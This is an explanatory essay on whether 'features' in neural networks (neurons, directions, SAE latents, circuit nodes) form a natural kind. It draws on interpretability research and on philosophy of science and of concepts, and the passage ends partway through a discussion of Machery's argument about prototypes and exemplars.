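# Are features in neural networks natural kinds, or should the term give way to terms for representational formats?

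## What is a feature in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and its builders do not know in advance what any of them will represent. Researchers therefore look for larger units that people can understand, which they call *features*. For example, a researcher might report that a language model has a feature for French text, which becomes active when the model processes a French sentence.

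Some researchers use "feature" for a part of the network, others for a property of the input, and those who mean a part of the network disagree about which part. The choice among these meanings matters only if the things they refer to behave differently, and researchers dispute whether they do. They therefore also dispute whether "feature" names one kind of thing, about which findings can accumulate, or several things that need separate names.

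### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input, one per neuron, is the layer's activation. Language models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation for every token.

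Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a layer of three neurons produces the activation (7, 1, 2) for a French sentence and (3, 4, 2) for an English one. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space along which one can read or change some quantity, and it can also be specified by three numbers, such as (0.8, −0.6, 0). One reads the quantity by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the two lists place by place and adding the results.

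- French: 7 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0 = 5.6 − 0.6 = 5
- English: 3 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0 = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0

All three neurons are active on both sentences, so none is active on French alone, but the direction gives 5 for one sentence and 0 for the other. Neurons are a special case of directions, since the dot product with (1, 0, 0) is the first neuron's number.

### From neurons to directions

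The first features researchers studied were neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) traces the field from early studies of image networks, which matched single neurons to visual concepts, to methods that look for units spread over many neurons. If every neuron had tracked exactly one property, a list of a network's neurons would also have been a list of the properties it detects, and nobody would have needed to say whether "feature" meant the neuron or the property.

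Many neurons do not track a single property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven language models from the Pythia family. They found some of what they call monosemantic neurons, which seemed to track a single property, and some polysemantic neurons, which became active on many unrelated phrases. A polysemantic neuron makes a poor unit of explanation because we can infer little about the input from knowing that the neuron is active.

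The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction nearly at right angles to the rest. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial input properties, of varying importance, with two numbers. When the properties were always present, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

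Fitting five directions into two dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives a dot product of about 0.31, so a property present at strength 1 makes each of its two neighbours read 0.31 when the true value is zero. The other two read −0.81, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes those readings. If the properties seldom occur together, the remaining false readings cause less error than leaving out three of the properties would. With more directions than neurons, each neuron lies partly along several directions, which makes it polysemantic.

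It is less clear how far this describes large models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what would carry over from their toy networks. Gurnee and colleagues found something like it in the early layers of the Pythia models, where small groups of polysemantic neurons detected compound words such as "social security". The middle layers, however, seemed to have neurons dedicated to broad contexts such as Python code. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

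The structure of transformers, the design behind most language models, gives another reason besides superposition to look beyond neurons. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. Nothing in the residual stream acts on one coordinate at a time. As Elhage and colleagues point out for representations of this sort, one could transform all the activations, undo the transformation in the weights that read them, and have an identical model with different coordinates. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and a researcher who wants meaningful units has to search for directions. There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because inside the blocks that hold them (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) the simple function acts on each number separately.

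### How researchers find and test features

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. To build one for French, a researcher collects activations from texts in several languages, labels each text as French or not, and trains the probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and compares the total with a threshold. This sum is a dot product, and the weights define a direction. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to a handful of neurons, sometimes just one, and searched for more than 100 properties. The results depend heavily on the choice of examples. If the training data contain only politicians' names and random words, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". Similarly, a neuron that responds only to French nouns will look like a neuron for French in general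 that fails to respond to much of it. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

Probes find only what the researcher has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of elements, called latents, while using only a few at a time. For an activation x, it computes the strengths of all the latents as f = g(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned table of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and g is a function that leaves most of the strengths at zero. Each latent also has its own direction, and the SAE approximates x by multiplying each direction by its latent's strength and adding the results. Training penalises bad reconstructions and, typically, the total strength of the active latents. For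 Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with 425,984 latents across 26 layers, compared with 239,616 neurons in the model's MLPs. People, or another language model, must then work out what each latent tracks by examining the texts on which it is active.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see how it affects the output. In the three-number example, adding five times the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) to the English activation (3, 4, 2) gives (7, 1, 2). This is the same activation the French sentence produced, so every later layer computes what it would for that sentence. Researchers call this kind of addition "steering". They also delete parts of an activation, by setting them to zero or to their average over many inputs, or replace them with values from a run on a different input.

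Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used deletion to reexamine neurons as units of analysis, testing grammatical agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the choice of verb form, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form, about as many as were needed in a comparable selection of SAE latents. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those measured the MLP's output after its final mixing step. Measuring before that step cut the number of units required by a factor of 100. The result undercuts the assumption that neurons are an outdated unit of analysis, but it doesn't show whether each neuron tracks one property.

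### Four uses of one word

Each of these methods produces something its users call a feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish four uses of the term in current work. A feature may be an individual neuron, as in the early studies. It may be a direction, chosen so that its dot product with the activation varies with some property of interest. In what they call the dominant current usage, it is a latent, an element of an SAE's dictionary. In research on circuits, the sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, it may be a node. Joshi and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis" and note that the different uses carry different assumptions about what makes a unit interpretable.

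The four uses overlap. Every latent has a direction, but latents account for only a minority of possible directions. Circuit nodes can be neurons, as they are for Arora and colleagues, or latents, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so calling something a node specifies its role in a behaviour but not what kind of thing it is. Whether something is a node also depends on the input. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared an input with an altered version, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents differed in activity, so the others could not be nodes for that example. Joshi and colleagues, for their own purposes, define a feature differently, as any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart), whose interpretability must be tested by experiment.

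In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because it includes the sum of "cat" and "car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that humans can understand. They objected that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. They preferred the third, which defines features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it was slightly circular and said they were not overly attached to it. This definition is also hard to apply, because finding out whether a small network's polysemantic neuron responds to two features or three would require knowing what happens in a larger network that perhaps nobody has trained.

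Barez and colleagues first define a *concept* as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, with or without a human name for it. They then define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition places the feature in the network rather than in the input. The structure can have any shape, including a direction or a manifold, which is a curved or many-dimensional set of activations such as a circle. Testing for a feature means intervening on the network at hand, with no reference to a larger network. A direction that a probe reads perfectly fails the definition if altering it makes no difference. The definition also allows a concept to have more than one feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a model's turning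 down of a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers it, but there may be other structures that also affect refusal and have not yet been identified.

### Vehicle, content and format

The Elhage and Barez definitions define different things, so they do not really compete. In his post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams observes that interpretability researchers slide between using "feature" for parts of a network and for what those parts respond to, often within one paper. An influential 2020 article on circuits says that networks consist of features, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features", which must be in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for what a neuron responds to, yet they also count curve detectors, which are parts of networks, as features.

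Philosophers of mind distinguish the *content* of a representation, which is what it is about, from its *vehicle*, which is the internal element that carries that content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this distinction separates two lines of research. One is about what a language model represents, for example whether it represents facts about its users. The other is about whether it does so with single neurons or with directions that span multiple neurons, and different evidence bears on that question.

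The distinction between vehicles and contents is needed because current papers define "feature" in both ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, which are vehicles. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, which are contents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reserves the word for the units of an SAE. Joshi and colleagues, though alert to the ambiguity, slip from one sense to the other. They introduce a feature as a piece of information encoded in activations, which is a content, but soon afterwards describe their four uses of the term as all referring to internal units on which one can intervene, which are vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates the senses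 more clearly, using "feature" for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for how strongly it is present.

A commenter on Williams's post replied that the double use does little harm, since in both senses a feature is one of the combinable parts into which researchers have broken down a whole. On this view, the more worrying confusion is between features that researchers identify by their local statistics and features that they identify by their effect on the whole computation. That is a fair point about priorities, but it concerns how to pick out vehicles, and it is hard to state clearly without first setting contents aside.

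For example, being French text is a content, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* documents one vehicle for it, a single neuron in a Pythia model. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, lists a possible second vehicle, latent 28503 of an SAE for the first layer of Pythia-70M. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled this latent "references to the French language or content related to French". That label would fit an English sentence about French grammar as well as a sentence in French, so the neuron and the latent may not share a content. The label is also an automatic guess from examples, and Neuronpedia shows no score for it.

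The remaining term, *format*, refers to the way vehicles are organised for use. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) ties format to the operations that vehicles can undergo, that is, which values each can take and how a change in one constrains the others. Format differs from vehicle roughly as the .jpg format differs from the floppy disk or CD that holds the file, a comparison drawn in *The Analog-Digital Distinction* (2021).

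Two networks could both keep track of a text's language but represent it in different formats. In the first, each language has its own direction, so an intervention can increase French without changing Spanish, and a bilingual page can score high on both. In the second, the languages sit at different points on a circle, and the activation's position on the circle gives the language. Any move towards Spanish may then be a move away from French, and averaging the two can produce a point that stands for Italian, or a point off the circle that stands for nothing. Both networks represent the same contents. A researcher who learned to steer the first and used the same method on the second would get it wrong, and knowing that each network "has a feature for French" would not help them foresee the mistake. A single network can also use more than one format. Fintan Mallory argues in *Formats of representation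 in large language models* that language models contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats side by side.

Given these terms, the question about features is mainly about vehicles. Nobody expects contents such as French text, dog heads and the Golden Gate Bridge to have much in common merely because networks track them, but vehicles such as neurons, directions, latents and manifolds might. If these vehicles share many properties for a common causal reason, so that what researchers learn about some of them holds for the others, then features are what philosophers call a natural kind, and the term is useful in explanations. If what holds for a vehicle depends mostly on its format, then researchers learn little about how it will behave from being told that it is a feature, and terms for the formats would be more useful.

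## What would make features a natural kind?

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we can expect the next piece to conduct it too. Few classes support inferences like this. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) gives an example of one that doesn't, the class of everything that has ended up within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. This class has a clear boundary and many members, but it is not a natural kind. No science has a law about it, and we can't learn about the rest of its members by studying some of them. Scientists want natural kinds, such as copper, because findings about the members they have examined carry over to members they haven't.

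Interpretability researchers depend on inferences of this sort. They cannot test every latent in one model by hand, let alone the features of every other model. A researcher who steers a few dozen latents and then writes about how features behave is treating those latents as samples of a kind. Whether that is reasonable depends on what makes the members of the class alike.

### Boyd's property clusters

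On an older view, the members of a natural kind share an essence, as all gold atoms have 79 protons. This view suits chemistry better than biology or psychology, where most generalisations have exceptions. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a natural kind is a class whose members tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism, usually causal, keeps those properties together. No member needs to have every property in the cluster. Boyd calls such kinds homeostatic property clusters. In *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, Taylor (2018) describes this account as overwhelmingly dominant in biology and psychology.

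Diseases are a good example. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that patients with the same disease tend to share symptoms, biological signs, responses to treatment and a prognosis because the same bodily process produces all of these. A doctor who recognises some of the symptoms can therefore predict which treatment will work, even for a patient who lacks one of the usual signs. Without the common process, the doctor would have no reason to expect a pattern among past patients to hold for the next one.

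Edouard Machery, a philosopher who uses Boyd's account to argue that "concept" does not name a natural kind, takes three conditions from it:

1. The members of the class tend to share a large set of scientifically relevant properties.
2. They share these properties because of some causal mechanism.
3. The set of properties is specific to the class, which means that no larger class shares them for the same reason.

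The third condition is that many of the properties the members share must be distinctive of the group. Spaniels' hearts share many properties, such as four chambers and a beat driven by electrical signals, and they share them because of a common cause. But almost all of these properties are equally true of other mammals' hearts, so the kind is the mammalian heart, and "spaniel heart" adds nothing. Features would fail this condition if everything researchers discovered about them also held for any direction in activation space, including random ones.

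The properties must also be discoveries. Boyd, whom Taylor quotes, says that the unity of the cluster is "causal rather than conceptual". Every SAE latent has a direction, and most latents are inactive on most inputs, because engineers designed SAEs that way. These properties therefore cannot help show that latents form a natural kind within the network. For that, latents would need to share other properties that nobody built in or used to select them.

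### How much depends on the investigator?

Taylor identifies three points on which two people who accept Boyd's conditions could still disagree. Nobody has said how many properties make a "large" set. People can also describe the properties coarsely or finely, and they can do the same with the mechanism, so that one person counts a single mechanism where another counts several. All three points matter for features. For example, whether a neuron that responds to French and a point on a circle of languages count as alike depends on how finely we describe them. Both carry information about the language of the text, but the neuron's activity varies in strength while the point varies in position.

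In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. If so, Boyd's account may not be objective enough to settle scientific disputes about kinds. For example, a researcher who wants to know why networks store more properties than they have neurons can describe a single mechanism behind all features, which is training that reduces errors in a layer with too little room. Another researcher, who wants to predict the effects of steering, counts two mechanisms because he separates the conditions under which training gives each language its own direction from those under which it arranges languages in a circle. Neither researcher is mistaken about the network.

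Craver's argument means that "Are features a natural kind?" is incomplete until someone says what the kind is supposed to be useful for. The answer is still not a matter of taste, mainly because once a researcher has said which properties she wants to predict, only experiments can show whether findings about some features carry over to others. A defender of Boyd can also point out that several mechanisms may jointly maintain one cluster, so finding two mechanisms does not automatically split the kind.

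### Functional kinds

A functional kind is a class whose members share a role, whatever they are made of. Ruth Millikan's *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* contrasts these categories with natural kinds. Hearts and beliefs that it is raining are each grouped by function, and she counts neither as a natural kind. She counts dogs and people as natural kinds, not functional categories.

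Barez and colleagues' definition makes features a functional kind, because a structure of any shape qualifies if it predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Everything that meets the definition will share those two properties, just as all sleeping pills cause sleep. But findings about some members of a functional kind may not extend to the others. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) illustrates this worry with secobarbital and diazepam, two sleeping pills that are chemically different and work in different ways. If a laboratory found that every sleeping pill it tested caused cancer, but it had tested only secobarbital, it would have learned very little about diazepam.

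Some philosophers hold that functional kinds, and not only natural kinds, can explain things. *How to Fix Kind Membership* argues that functional kinds play the same role in mechanistic explanations as natural kinds are supposed to play in standard ones. Mechanistic explanations account for a system's behaviour by its parts and what they do. Mechanistic interpretability aims at explanations of this sort, so a purely functional category of features could be useful to it. But one can explain how a particular clock works by describing its spring, without knowing anything that holds for every timekeeper. Similarly, showing that a feature explains one network's behaviour does not show that findings about features generalise.

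### Money and jade

Philosophers of mind long disputed whether a class with physically varied members can support generalisations. The dispute began with the idea of multiple realisability, which is that a psychological kind such as pain might be realised by brain states in mammals, electronic states in computers, and something else in extraterrestrials (*Multiple Realizability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

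Fodor defended such kinds with an example from economics. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good: people spend the coin with less silver in it and keep the better one. If the law is true, it applies to monetary exchanges in general, which can involve strings of shells, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items, but this doesn't affect whether the law is true or how well the evidence supports it. For Fodor, the kinds of a science are whatever its laws are about, so money can be a kind in economics without being one in physics. An economist who insisted on a separate kind for each physical form of money would lose the generalisation. Fodor also expected laws about such kinds to have exceptions. When one physical form breaks the pattern, a lower-level science explains why, and the exception doesn't refute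 the law.

Jaegwon Kim replied in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) with the case of jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures but were once thought to be one mineral. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, and we then learn from the records that they were all jadeite. The samples strongly support "jadeite is green" but provide no support for "nephrite is green". "Jade is green" may still be true, but evidence from some jade does not support claims about all jade the way it would if jade were a genuine kind.

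Block gives a medical example of the same problem, in which ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them is also a person who has arthritis or lupus. If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, about whom the data contain no information. A class can be divided in two and still support inferences from one part to the other. Emeralds are either African or non-African, and green African emeralds are good evidence that the others are green. The inference fails when the two groups differ in ways that matter to the property in question.

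Kim then argued that pain is in the same position as jade. Suppose that pain consists in one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. Each instance of pain has only the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, it is because of how human brains are wired, so we have no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose wiring is different. Kim concluded that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptilian pain, but no science of pain in general.

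Fodor later answered that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain could have realisers that do not yet exist. Block, who reports this answer, thinks it helps Kim, because an open list of realisers is even less likely to support inferences than a closed one. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds Fodor wavering over whether the independence of the higher-level sciences concerns our knowledge or how the world is. Convenience for investigators with limited abilities would be a reason to keep a term like "feature", but it would not show that features are a natural kind.

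Block's own position lies between the two. He observes that things with the same function are seldom completely different, because the laws of nature limit how one can build something that performs a complicated task, and because selection, learning and design push different systems towards similar solutions. Eyes that evolved separately resemble each other because each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough. We should therefore expect different realisers to share the properties that matter to the task, but usually not those that result from the peculiarities of a particular realiser.

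Block has examples of both from psychology. Roger Shepard found that when an animal or person learns a response to one stimulus, the probability of giving the same response to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two stimuli in an abstract psychological space. The pattern held for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code, and a good engineer would build it into almost any creature that had to learn from examples. By contrast, when American airmen flew in unpressurised planes in the Second World War, the expansion of their sinuses brought back the pain of old dental work, an effect we shouldn't expect in a Martian. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on the properties one wants to infer.

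### One content, many vehicles

The same dispute arises when different vehicles carry the same content. Three language models might each track whether a text is French, one with a single neuron, another with a direction spread over thousands of neurons, and the third with a position on a circle of languages. The neuron, the direction and the position all fall under "the feature for French", just as jadeite and nephrite both fall under "jade", or shells and dollar bills under "money".

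Following Fodor, we can look for generalisations that hold whatever format a feature takes. One candidate is that when a model's feature for French is active, French words become more likely in its output. If this rule fails for a model with a circular arrangement, the arrangement explains the exception. We can also check which formats the experiments covered, as Kim's argument gives us reason to do. If every successful steering experiment used a neuron or a direction, no number of them provides evidence about circles, even if the researchers described their results as findings about features.

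If Block is right, both claims can be true because they are about different properties. Training rewards all three models for predicting French text well, so it should make each vehicle respond to French and influence the choice of the next word. But training doesn't similarly guarantee the properties that depend on format, such as whether deleting French will leave Spanish intact. Much interpretability research is about these properties, since a researcher who wants to edit or monitor a model has to know what an intervention will do.

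Kim's position also leaves some room for features. He accepts that a science of human psychology is possible because humans are physically alike in the relevant ways. If transformers trained on similar text represent French in similar ways, then "the feature for French in such transformers" could meet his standard. But he also allows that one system may realise the same state in more than one way. If a single model has a direction for French in one layer and languages arranged in a circle in another, a claim about the feature has to be limited to one format, not just to that model. Kim's reasoning then leads to replacing "feature" with terms for formats.

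### Three separate questions

So far the discussion has moved between features in general and the feature for French. These raise different questions, and people often confuse both with a third question about how networks relate to the world.

The category "feature" includes every feature in every network, whether it represents French text, dog heads, curves or politicians. The category is a natural kind if its members have a good deal in common simply as features, so that we can learn something about a feature for French from an experiment on a curve detector.

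A particular feature, such as the feature for French text, might be a kind whose members are the vehicles for that content in many different models. Universality, the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, is mainly about whether particular features are kinds. Some could be kinds while others are not. Even if every particular feature studied so far were a kind, "feature" in general might not be one. For example, models might always represent French with a direction and days of the week with a circle. Similarly, a biologist can be sure that tigers are a real group and still doubt that "species" means the same for tigers and bacteria.

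Whether a network's features match the kinds in the world is a question about the features' contents. A network could have a good feature for being within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, with a single direction that researchers can read and steer, even though Fodor uses that property as an example of something that is not a natural kind. Conversely, a network might track gold, which is a natural kind, with a mix of unrelated vehicles.

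Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examines a version of the question about the world, namely whether networks learn the concepts humans use and whether they store each one in a single unit. He says part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

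Freiesleben finds evidence both for and against the view that networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its original data. Researchers can also find a direction for a human concept and test whether moving along it changes a classifier's predictions. They have found image classifiers that rely on colour to recognise fire engines and, more worryingly, on gender to recognise aprons. But adding noise that people cannot see to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon. Later work suggests that such errors come partly from patterns that are reliable but that humans do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

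He is more sceptical about single units. In a well-known study of image networks, researchers measured the overlap between the region where a unit was most active and the region people had labelled with a concept. Even the best examples reached only about 30 per cent, and the researchers counted a unit as a detector at 4 per cent overlap. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers removed units in a follow-up study, performance on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. These results count against the idea of one unit per concept, but not against directions, which the experiments on fire engines and aprons used.

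Not all human concepts are natural kinds. "Metro" is a human concept but not a natural kind, and Freiesleben allows that many of our concepts may be social conventions. If networks did arrive at the natural kinds of science only by learning to predict, this would suggest that humans can find them in the same way, without the inborn sense for kinds that the philosopher W. V. Quine attributed to us. That would be an important discovery about kinds in the world, but it would leave open whether the features that represent those kinds are themselves a natural kind.

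### What should we observe if features are a kind?

Boyd's conditions, together with the jade argument, lead to five tests of the category "feature":

- Features share properties that nobody used to find or define them. For example, measurements on one set of features should allow researchers to predict how strongly an untested feature will respond to steering, or how much it will interfere with its neighbours.
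- The predictions hold across formats and methods. Researchers who learn something from neurons or single directions should find that it is also true of latents and manifolds. They should break their samples down by type first, to make sure that the evidence does not all come from the jadeite.
- The shared properties have a common cause in the network, and changing the cause changes them together. Elhage and colleagues' experiment, in which they made the input properties of toy networks rarer, is an example of how to test this. The cause must not lie in the researchers' tools, so an SAE should not produce the same cluster of properties from a network that has never been trained.
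- The properties are specific to features. Random directions, and directions that a probe can read but the network does not use, should lack them.
- Knowing that something is a feature improves predictions even for someone who already knows its format. If the format alone predicts everything that matters, the kinds are the formats.

Researchers can run the same tests on a particular feature, such as the one for French text, by treating its vehicles in different models as the members of the class. Since nobody can say how many shared properties are enough for a natural kind, the results are easiest to interpret by comparing different ways of grouping the same vehicles. Researchers can group them as features, by format, or by the method that found them, and see which grouping best predicts the results of the next experiment.

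## Why did some philosophers want to drop "concept" from psychology?

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about "concept". From the 1970s on, they disagreed about whether a person's concept of dogs is a summary of what dogs are typically like, a collection of memories of particular dogs, or a small theory about dogs. Each camp looked for experimental results that its theory explained easily and the others did not. Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), points out that this strategy makes sense only if a single theory should explain all the results. If "concept" covers several kinds of thing that have little in common, each theory may be right about one of them, and a result that supports one theory may be no evidence against the others.

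Machery had argued in his book *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that this is the situation psychologists are in, and that they should replace "concept" with "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory". The proposal to replace "feature" with terms for formats follows the same pattern. A journal published the précis alongside critical commentaries and Machery's response, so it is possible to follow the dispute one step at a time. His argument has six steps:

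1. A concept of dogs, in the psychologists' sense, is a body of knowledge about dogs that a person uses by default when thinking about them.
2. People typically have at least three such bodies of knowledge: a prototype (what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (particular dogs they remember) and a theory (what makes dogs the way they are).
3. These are three separate concepts of dogs, not three parts of one concept.
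4. Prototypes, exemplars and theories have little in common, so concepts are not a natural kind.
5. Scientists should drop a term that does not pick out a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs.
6. The benefits of keeping "concept" do not clearly outweigh the costs.

Machery calls the view in steps 2 to 4 the heterogeneity hypothesis. He calls the rule in step 5, and the kind of argument that relies on it, scientific eliminativism.

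### Knowledge that people use by default

Most people know a lot about dogs that they rarely need. For Machery, a person's concept of dogs is only the knowledge that the person retrieves from long-term memory by default when making a judgement about dogs. That knowledge must also be used in most or all of the higher mental abilities, such as sorting things into categories, drawing inferences and understanding sentences. This requirement excludes our implicit knowledge of grammar, which we use only for language. The rest of what a person knows about dogs is background knowledge, which they can call on when the default knowledge is not enough.

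Default knowledge comes to mind quickly, automatically, and in every context. In his response to the commentaries, Machery says that coming to mind in every context is the essential property and probably explains the other two. For example, people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man, even though a day-old cheetah can't, because "cheetah" makes them think of a healthy adult. Given time, they could imagine an old, three-legged cheetah and agree that a man can outrun a cheetah, but Machery predicts that they would reject that sentence if they had to answer quickly.

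Lawrence Barsalou tested something close to this in 1982 by measuring how quickly people could confirm that a thing has a certain property. They confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof after reading about a roof being renovated than after reading about one creaking under a repairman. So people seem to think of the smell of skunks in any context, but of walking on roofs only when it is relevant.

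Löhr, in *Are concepts a natural kind?* (2023), argues that Machery shouldn't have made default use part of the definition. Machery's concepts are stocks of knowledge for sorting things and making inferences. These could change from one situation to the next and still produce regular behaviour, so long as certain facts, such as that dogs bark, were available in most situations. Philosophers often say that concepts must be stable because otherwise we could not reason. If "table" meant one thing in "all tables are made of wood" and another in "this is a table", we could not infer that this table is made of wood. But this argument is about concepts as the building blocks of beliefs, which Machery's are not. Löhr adds that many leading psychologists now prefer a view on which concepts change in something like this way. Eleanor Rosch, whose work began the research on prototypes, wrote in 1999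 that people create prototypes afresh on each occasion.

Machery answers that people may first retrieve their default knowledge and then adjust it to the situation. He also argues that people's judgements vary only moderately. When the same person rates twice how typical various things are of a category, the two sets of ratings correlate at about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 between different people. These correlations and Barsalou's experiment are good evidence that people have some default knowledge, but they don't show that psychologists should call only that knowledge a concept. Löhr would define a concept as any body of information that underlies higher cognition, which lets him include what people realise only on reflection. This broad definition matters when he argues that a prototype and a theory of the same thing belong together.

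### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

A prototype of dogs is statistical knowledge about their properties, for example that they usually bark and have four legs, fur and a tail. To decide whether an animal is a dog, a person compares it with this list, and in most models each match adds a fixed amount to a similarity score. Prototypes explain why people recognise typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, which is called the typicality effect. A Labrador matches more of the list than a Komondor, whose coat looks like a mop, so people recognise the Labrador as a dog faster.

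An exemplar is knowledge about one member of the category, such as Fido or Rover. To classify a new animal, a person compares it with each remembered dog, and most models give extra weight to close resemblances. Suppose someone remembers three dogs and meets two new animals. The first closely resembles one dog but not the others, with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The second moderately resembles all three, at 0.5 each. If we add the similarities, both animals score 1.5. If we square them first, which is one way to add the extra weight, the first animal scores 0.99 and the second 0.75. Exemplars therefore explain why people sometimes classify a thing by its close resemblance to one case they remember, even when the thing isn't typical of the category.

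A theory of dogs is knowledge about causes, functions and laws, such as that dogs are born to dogs. Such knowledge explains why people sometimes ignore appearances. The psychologist Frank Keil found that when a raccoon had been made to look exactly like a skunk, people still judged it to be a raccoon. If they had compared the animal with a prototype or with skunks they remembered, they would have judged it to be a skunk.

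Machery's evidence that people have all three comes partly from research on inference. When people judge whether a property of one category also belongs to another, they usually rely on how similar or typical the categories are, which suggests that they use prototypes or exemplars. But when Proffitt and colleagues (2000) asked landscapers, taxonomists and park workers to make such judgements about trees, these experts often reasoned about possible causal mechanisms instead. People also vary in how they categorise things. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) reports experiments in which some people used exemplars, a few used prototypes and others used both.

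Other evidence comes from conflicting classifications. If two separate processes can classify the same object, they should sometimes disagree, and people should then be slower or less consistent. Allen and Brooks (1991) found that people could have both a rule and a set of remembered cases for the same category, and that the two could lead to conflicting answers. Smith and colleagues (1998) replicated this and found signs that two brain networks were involved. These studies are good evidence that people can represent one category in two ways, but weaker support for Machery's own list of the main kinds of concept, which leaves out rules because few categories outside the laboratory have strict definitions.

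The division between prototypes and exemplars is the least secure part of the hypothesis. Zaki and Cruz's commentary discusses experiments in which prototype models predicted individual people's answers better than a restricted exemplar model. When other researchers let one more of the exemplar model's parameters vary, it consistently did better than the prototype model. Virtel and Piccinini add that even if people use both prototypes and exemplars, they may use them in a single process. Machery also discusses a patient with amnesia, E.P., who could classify patterns of dots but could not recognise ones he had seen. This looked like a case of prototypes surviving without exemplars, until other researchers found that people can do well on the classification test without having studied any of the patterns.

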